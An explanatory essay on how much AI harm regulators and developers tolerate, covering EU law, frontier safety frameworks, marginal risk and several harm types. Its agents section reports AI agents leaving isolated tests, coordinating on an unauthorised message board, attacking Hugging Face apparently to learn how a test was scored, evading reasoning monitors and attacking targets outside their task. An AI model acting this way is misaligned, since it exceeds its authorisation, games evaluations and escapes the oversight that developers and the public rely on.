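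Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. In an invented example, a cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and each of its two backups fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million years. But if both backups share a power supply that fails 1 time in 200, the risk rises to about 1 in 20,000 a year. If the accident could kill 100 people, that increase makes the plant's risk unacceptable rather than tolerable.

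ONR admits that severe, rare accidents are very hard to quantify. It expects operators to make cautious assumptions and to support their case with several independent arguments. It also warns that excessive caution can be counterproductive. If an analyst assumes that a severe accident would overwhelm every defence, adding another will seem pointless.

AI developers have much less evidence to base this decision on. They can measure how often a filter fails against known attacks, but attackers look for new ones, and the failure rates change with each new model. A method that gets past one filter may also get past the next, so multiplying the filters' failure rates as if they were independent could make a system look thousands of times safer than it is.

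### What the EU AI Act bans and what it tolerates

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, uses both strict prevention and tolerance. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, or using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company can't avoid them by showing that the benefits exceed the harm. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

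Even these bans have limits. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and the ban on manipulative techniques covers only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must identify the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must then eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and control the rest. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't set a numerical limit. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set themselves in advance. In most cases they also assess their own compliance, so two companies with similar hiring tools could accept quite different error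 rates.

Judging the whole system is harder than judging each hazard. If a system has ten independent hazards that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone in a year, each is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so. These risks can be added up, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI can also cause economic losses, discrimination and a loss of trust, and that there is little guidance on combining them.

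Article 9 does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type. The law also added bans that apply from December 2026, including one on AI-generated intimate images.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and say which levels they consider acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The Code lets each company choose the acceptable level and estimate risks in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers.

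The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should allow for tests that underestimate a model's capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous once it can complete 30% of the steps in an attack. If testing could understate the score by 5 percentage points and better tools could add another 10 before the next test, the developer should act when the model scores 15%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' policies often omit this margin.

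### How developers set their levels

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Most rely on capability thresholds, such as the ability to give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. If a developer's tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards before release, and in some frameworks before further development.

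A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and safeguards stop 95% of attackers from getting its help. With 20 attackers a year, the model adds 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. With 200 attackers, the same model with the same safeguards adds one every five years.

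*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no evidence to 100% for the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%.

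All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk that the company will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None expressed the tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

Some companies define severe harm. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't include a probability, so it leaves the accepted level of harm almost completely open. It is compatible with a 1% yearly chance of $200 billion in damage, which has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, and with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance, which has an expected cost of $2 million a year. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than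 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the severity in ONR's second target, but ONR also gives a probability.

The low scores have several possible explanations. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create false precision. These are good reasons to distrust a developer's claim that its risk is 1 in 100,000, but weaker reasons not to state a tolerance, because a company can decide what risk it would accept before it can measure the risk it has. Stating a tolerance would also make it obvious when the company relaxed it.

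The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

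### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares three of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. The passages they quote from Anthropic's framework appear to predate its February 2026 revision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | Under 10% | 16% | Under 10% |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level | High and Critical capability | Critical Capability Levels |
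| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Bodies that the framework does not name |

OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and sets no criteria for accepting risk from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's older policy described what safeguards had to achieve at its third safety level but not at its fourth. In all three cases, outsiders would find it hard to predict whether the company would release a particular model.

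Anthropic's older policy came close to setting an upper limit. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

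This makes the level of harm that Anthropic accepts depend on its rivals. A pause may achieve little if another company soon releases a similar model. But a limit that applies only when a company is ahead gives no protection in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest. Outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic to pause, although it still might. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some training in 2026 after incidents with AI agents.

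Anthropic explained its decision publicly and at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 without clear justification. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of doubling the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, which is much harder to check.

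### What does a release add?

Many developers judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, the developer's previous model and competitors' models. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

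If each developer takes the riskiest existing model as its baseline, accepted harm can rise step by step. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% without advanced AI, and every developer accepts an increase of up to a fifth. The developers release models in turn, and each uses its full allowance.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by this release (percentage points) | Added since the start (percentage points) |
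|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 1.44% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Fifth | 2.49% | 0.41 | 1.49 |
| Tenth | 6.19% | 1.03 | 5.19 |

Suppose a test allows each release to raise the yearly risk of an attack by up to 20% over the previous release, and the risk starts at 1%. Ten releases that each add the full 20% would all pass, but the risk would rise to about 6.2%. The tenth would add more than the first three together. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the expected cost would rise from $100 million to $619 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues describe this danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anybody noticing. If the test compared every release with the original 1% instead, no release could take the risk above 1.2%.

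The problem comes from allowing an increase in risk each time. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must add no more risk than the best existing ones, so its baseline also moves, but only towards safety.

Accepted harm can also rise without any steps. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 3% if at least one capable model is available without strong safeguards, and 1% otherwise. Two developers offer such models. If either withdrew its model, attackers would use the other, so each developer can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they have raised the yearly chance of an attack by two percentage points.

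The same example also supports the best defence of marginal risk. With $10 billion of damage per attack, the extra two percentage points cost $200 million a year. Suppose strong safeguards would cost each developer $50 million a year. If only one developer adds them, it spends $50 million and prevents nothing. It is therefore reasonable for a single company not to count harm that would happen anyway, as it was in the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. Stelling and colleagues note a similar argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors used weaker safeguards.

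If both developers added safeguards, however, they would spend $100 million and prevent $200 million of harm. A law or an agreement that bound both could achieve this. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible measure for a company deciding alone, but a regulator can change what all the companies do, so it should track total risk against a fixed baseline instead. Total risk would be an unfair test of a single release, because it would include all the risk that rival companies had added.

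Anthropic's older policy partly did this. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk would be small. But Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government to reduce it. Acknowledging the risk is more honest than calling it acceptable, although the risk would remain if the government did nothing.

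### Preparing for prevention to fail

An acceptance criterion usually concerns the chance that something goes wrong, but the harm also depends on what happens next. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that frontier frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how to respond when prevention fails. Even if safeguards stop 99% of 500 serious attempts a year, five still succeed.

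Mengesha gives examples of incidents that the frameworks don't plan for. A cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model might copy itself out of a company's control without becoming more capable. The response would involve AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments, some of which would be discussing the problem for the first time. Other fields have prepared for this kind of coordination. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a standard scale for classifying accidents.

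Companies have little reason to pay for such preparation, because everyone benefits from it. Publishing a plan also leaves them less freedom to decide later. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government bodies would file plans for specified scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

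Nobody has tried this registry, and a company could file an impressive plan that it couldn't carry out. Some companies also neglect emergency procedures more than others. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA 75% for its procedures, which include regular safety drills, and Anthropic 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft scored 10% or less. These scores cover each company's own response, but Mengesha mainly argues that the plans have to fit together.

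Better recovery changes how much harm is worth preventing. In the two-policy example, suppose that a good response would reduce the damage from any remaining harm by 40%. Leaving aside what the response costs, the totals become:

- strict prevention: 60 + 0.03H
- tolerance: 10 + 0.33H

The better response raises the break-even harm from about 100 to about 167. If H is 150, strict prevention is cheaper without the better response, at 67.5 a year against 92.5 for tolerance. With it, tolerance is cheaper, at 59.5 against 64.5 for strict prevention. The better response is worth up to 8 a year, because it lowers the cost of the cheaper policy from 67.5 to 59.5.

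This is a reason to tolerate more harm only if the recovery works. Suppose a regulator chooses tolerance because it expects the response to reduce damage by 40%, but the response reduces it by only 10%. With H at 150, the total loss is about 84 under tolerance and would have been about 67 under strict prevention. Drills can test whether a recovery plan works before anyone relaxes a safeguard because of it.

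Recovery also reduces some harms much more than others. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall published model weights or revive the victims of an attack. For irreversible harms like these, a better response barely changes the break-even point. Mengesha doesn't think the argument weakens the case for prevention and still considers prevention the best investment against existential risks. Where society has little capacity to recover, safety depends almost entirely on prevention, so the acceptable chance that prevention fails is lower.

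## Which policy fits which AI harm?

The choice between strict prevention and tolerance depends on more than how well society can recover. The table compares five harms on six questions. Many of the answers are judgements, because researchers have measured few of these things well.

| Question | Biological and chemical weapons | Sexual images of children or non-consenting adults | Self-harm, delusion and dependence | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Fraud |
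|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does damage jump? | Yes, one attack could be catastrophic | No, but each image can do serious harm | A few cases are fatal; many build up slowly | It can, if many agents act together | Rarely |
| Does the harm spread? | A pathogen can; a chemical doesn't | Yes, people copy and share images | Little is known | Yes, agents can pass on methods | Yes, criminals copy methods |
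| What share is reported? | Too few attacks to tell | Unknown, probably small | Unknown, smallest for slow harms | Unknown; developers hold the logs | Unknown, probably higher for large losses |
| Can it be reversed? | No | Seldom | Dependence sometimes, death never | Sometimes | Often, if someone refunds the money |
| What does strictness cost legitimate users? | A lot for biologists | Almost nothing for apps built to undress people, more for general image tools | Possibly a source of help | Delays and interrupted tasks | A lot, because the requests look ordinary |
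| Can offenders turn to another tool? | Partly | Yes | Users can switch chatbots | Often there is no offender | Yes, easily |
| Which policy does the evidence favour? | Strict prevention, moderately firmly | Strict prevention, firmly for purpose-built apps | Tolerance for adults, weakly; strict limits for children | Strict prevention for the most capable agents, fairly firmly | Tolerance, fairly firmly for text |

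### Biological and chemical weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of what language models add to laboratory work, held in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

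So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

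Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models increased success at a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Either policy could be right within that range. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI a novice attack causing $100 billion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as success at a typical task. A 1.4-fold increase adds $40 million a year to the expected damage, and a 2.62-fold increase adds $162 million. The break-even harm under the costs in the two-policy example is $100 million, so tolerance is better at $40 million and strict prevention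 at $162 million.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models have improved and attackers may be more skilled than their participants. Language models also helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so more skilled users might have got more out of them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

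Developers have since become less confident that their models are safe without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* distinguishes help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement it called much less clear than for previous models. It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July 2026.

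*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that the model probably stays below CB-2. But it notes that only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of these risks.

The evidence moderately favours strict prevention for the general public. The case rests mainly on how bad and irreversible an attack would be, because these studies don't measure how much AI raises the chance of one. The best argument for tolerance is that a lack of practical skill seems to stop most novices anyway, while a broad block delays legitimate research every day. Screening by DNA and chemical suppliers might prevent more attacks than a broad block for each scientist it inconveniences.

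A new trial with current models and trained participants could reverse this judgement if even its highest plausible estimate of the benefit from AI were close to zero. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### Sexual images

The EU has chosen strict prevention for AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Its bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review.

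Nobody knows how many fake intimate images exist, but they make up a large part of the recorded AI harm to children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classifies 447 of its 1,331 incidents, about a third, as sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving fake intimate images in the AI Incident Database and says the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents surged when "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, became easy to find online. These apps don't need the most capable models, so the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks would not cover them.

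In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an AI app to turn photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which they passed around. The girls had never used the app, so they could not have protected themselves by changing its settings or refusing its terms. Once images have circulated in a school, deleting the originals does little to repair the damage.

Banning an app with no legitimate use, such as DeepNude, deprives people of almost nothing worthwhile. The choice is harder for general image tools, because people have good reasons to edit photographs of themselves and others, and a sensitive filter may reject a medical picture or a family beach photograph. The case for tolerating some harm is strongest for these tools. A developer could use a less sensitive filter and quickly remove abusive images when victims report them, though other people may already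 have seen them. The evidence therefore favours strict prevention in both cases, but less strongly for general tools.

It is also unclear whether the EU's ban will work in practice, because it has no enforcement record yet. The incidents involving children suggest that regulators will need to look beyond malicious users. Of the 447 sexual cases, the researchers attributed 100 mainly to malicious use, 138 to uses of AI that broke the norms of its setting, and 78 to failures to follow rules. They treat these categories as provisional because the people classifying the incidents often disagreed.

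If the number of victims stayed the same after the ban because offenders had moved to models on their own computers, strict filters on general tools would be hard to justify. Regulators would do better to spend the money on stopping distribution. They would still have little reason to allow nudify apps, since honest users would gain nothing. A rise in reports alone would not show that the ban had failed, since more victims may be coming forward.

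### Self-harm, delusion and dependence

A developer could program a chatbot to end every conversation about suicide. OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users imply that this would affect more than a million people a week, some of whom may have nobody else to talk to.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists 409 incidents of psychological harm to children, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Some involve recommendation systems on social media rather than chatbots. Databases undercount slow harms, so these numbers don't reliably show whether compulsive use or self-harm is more common.

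The study also describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. In a case like this, no single message has to break a rule, so a stricter filter on individual messages might not help. The researchers recommend assessing whole conversations, giving guardians some oversight, and requiring chatbots to escalate when a child shows signs of self-harm. They also want companion features and intimate role-play off by default for minors.

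OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports safer answers when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. It also reports more consistent limits for users under 18, and fewer unnecessary refusals than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, which measure the model's answers rather than what happens to users.

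Whether it is safer for a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide depends on how often the discussion helps. Suppose that 1,000 people at risk bring up suicide, and that the chatbot makes matters worse for 20 of them and helps 100, for instance by persuading them to call a friend. Refusing would prevent the harm to the 20 but also deny help to the 100, so it is better only if the average harm is more than five times as large as the average benefit. If the chatbot helps only ten people, refusal is better whenever the average harm is more than half as large as the average benefit. Incident databases can't supply these numbers because they leave out the people the chatbot helped.

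When a user asks about suicide, a chatbot can withhold dangerous information without ending the conversation, and put the user in touch with a crisis service. Delusions are harder to handle this way because, although a filter can detect a question about suicide, it may not detect a chatbot gradually agreeing with a false belief over several weeks.

For adults, the evidence weakly favours tolerating some risk in these conversations while strictly preventing any encouragement of self-harm. For children, strict limits on companion features are easier to justify because they sacrifice less than banning the subject would, and because children are more easily persuaded than adults. The best argument for being stricter with adults too is that death is irreversible and a developer can easily mistake a lack of reports for safety. If a randomised study found that people did better when the chatbot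 immediately referred them to a human service than when it kept talking, the judgement for adults should change.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can do harm that no user asked for. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), two OpenAI employees said the agents had used the board to share security flaws they had found.

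The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A developer relying on its internal records may therefore miss even a large incident for a week.

Running many agents at once makes a rare failure much more likely. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out of its test environment, there is an 11% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will get out. If that agent can show the others how, hundreds more could get out too.

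OpenAI responded with strict prevention. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks, then kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also tested whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Astra attempted this in none of the tests, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

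Independent testing was less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much more dangerous in UK AISI's, so good behaviour in one simulation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to.

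On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic has had incidents too, with Anadolu Agency reporting in July that the company's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

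These incidents are a fairly strong reason for strict prevention with the most capable agents, especially during training and testing, when developers run many agents at once and bear much of the burden of delay themselves. The best argument against long pauses is that rivals may continue with weaker precautions.

Tolerance makes more sense for minor mistakes by agents that customers use every day. Many of these mistakes, such as changing the wrong file, are easy to undo if the user has a backup. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, might prevent most of the damage with fewer interruptions.

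Developers could relax the strict rules if independent testers found that agents stayed within their limits in many different simulations. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, a group of 1,200 agents would have the 11% chance of a failure calculated above.

### Fraud

Payment companies already tolerate some fraud. They could stop nearly all of it by declining every unusual payment, but they would turn away too many honest customers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, at an average of $200 each. An extra check would stop 30 of them, saving $6,000, but would also decline 2% of the honest payments. If each wrongly declined payment costs $5 in lost business and annoyance, the check costs almost $10,000. The check is worth having only if the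 average fraud exceeds $333.

A request for help with fraud often looks just as ordinary. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes tests of 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. The tests simulated criminals with different levels of skill who built a plan over several steps. In more than 20,000 evaluations, 88.5% of the answers scored low on how directly a criminal could use them, and 67.5% scored low on how much they improved on a basic web search.

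Only 5% to 7% of the answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals. A stricter filter on a well-protected hosted model would therefore prevent little of the fraud these tests measured but could block a lot of ordinary business writing.

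This fairly firmly favours tolerance for text. Hosted models should keep their present safeguards, while banks and police deal with much of the remaining fraud. The best case for strict prevention is that a single scam can take someone's life savings, and many victims never report it or get their money back. Also, UK AISI measured how useful each answer was, not how many people a criminal could contact at once with an AI system writing the messages.

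The tests didn't cover artificial voices, images or video. If hosted voice tools helped criminals imitate a victim's relatives far more convincingly than freely available tools did, stricter limits would be worthwhile, such as requiring proof that a speaker has consented to having their voice copied.

### Strict for the public, open to verified users

Cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same help, shows how a developer can combine the two policies. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore gives different users different levels of access:

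- The public can use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security. At launch, OpenAI blocked advanced work such as creating exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get more refusals than other members of the public.
- Verified defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some of the safeguards for common defensive work.
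- A smaller group can use Daybreak Red, which offers specialised models for work such as authorised attacks on a client's own systems.

Verification helps because it changes the probability that a request is misuse. Suppose an answer is worth $50 to a defender but does $500,000 of damage if an attacker gets it. By the filter formula, the developer should refuse if more than about 1 in 10,000 requests are malicious. If 1 in 1,000 requests from the public are malicious, but only 1 in 100,000 from verified defenders, the developer should refuse the public and answer the defenders. But if thieves took over enough verified accounts to send 1 in 5,000 of the requests from those accounts, the developer should refuse the defenders too.

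OpenAI asks for more than proof of identity. According to the company's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), safeguards for its security partners can include a defined scope for each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight. The partners' customers don't get direct access to the models.

The middle tier, Daybreak Blue, may add little for advanced security work. Axios reports that in OpenAI's tests of the previous generation, the specialised model answered 95% of requests for such work, the Blue version answered 2%, and ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. Blue may still be useful for simpler tasks, but a defender who needs help with advanced ones has to qualify for Red.

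Verified users also face drawbacks. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI told individual members it would train its models on their Daybreak Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had opted out of training. Those sessions can contain clients' code and unrepaired flaws. After protests, OpenAI promised a way to opt out. Individuals will also need a business account to keep using Daybreak Blue through the API, which lets their own software use the model. Small teams and independent researchers may find such conditions harder to meet than large companies do.

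The benefits look substantial, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published by OpenAI, says the EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws, since repaired, in software used across EU institutions. In a separate review with models from several developers, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes an offer of up to $1 million in free credits to American states and water utilities after attacks on water systems. Such credits can help defenders who could not otherwise afford access.

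In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for some Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company spent $1.2 million on a search that produced patches for 948 potential flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. That is less than $1,300 per flaw. Preventing one serious attack could save more than the search cost, so withholding such a model from all defenders could be very expensive.

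Tiered access suits cybersecurity and biology because many legitimate users belong to organisations that can vouch for them. It works poorly for fraud and self-harm, since almost anyone might need help with a business email or a personal crisis. It also does little to prevent unauthorised actions by agents, because a trustworthy user's agent can still exceed its instructions.

### When offenders can use another model

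A strict policy by one developer prevents only the harm that offenders can't do with another tool. In the two-policy example, strict prevention costs 50 more than tolerance and removes a further half of the baseline harm. If a share s of that further half reappears because offenders switch to another model, the baseline harm at which strict prevention breaks even with tolerance rises from 100 to 100/(1 − s).

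| Share of the further reduction that reappears elsewhere | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| All of it | None: tolerance is always cheaper |

Openly available models increase this share because anyone with suitable hardware can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Even a law requiring every company that hosts a model to refuse the same requests would not change this.

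Legitimate users are less likely to switch than malicious ones, particularly if their employer requires approved software. Displacement therefore reduces the amount of misuse a strict policy prevents much more than the amount of legitimate work it blocks. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

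But s can be well below 100% even when another model is available. A casual offender may not bother to set one up, and the open model may be worse at the task. For fraud, UK AISI's results suggest that open models are already the better tool for a criminal. For biological weapons, the most capable hosted models may still offer help that open ones can't match, so strict prevention is worth more while that gap lasts.

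Suppose H is 250 and open models will catch up in two years. Until then, strict prevention costs 75 a year less than tolerance. Afterwards, if every offender switches to open models, strict prevention costs 50 a year more and prevents no additional harm. The developer should then relax the restriction, but the two years are useful if defenders spend them repairing software or if DNA suppliers improve their screening. A developer that restricts a model for this reason should test the best open models regularly, because the restriction is worth keeping only while they lag behind.
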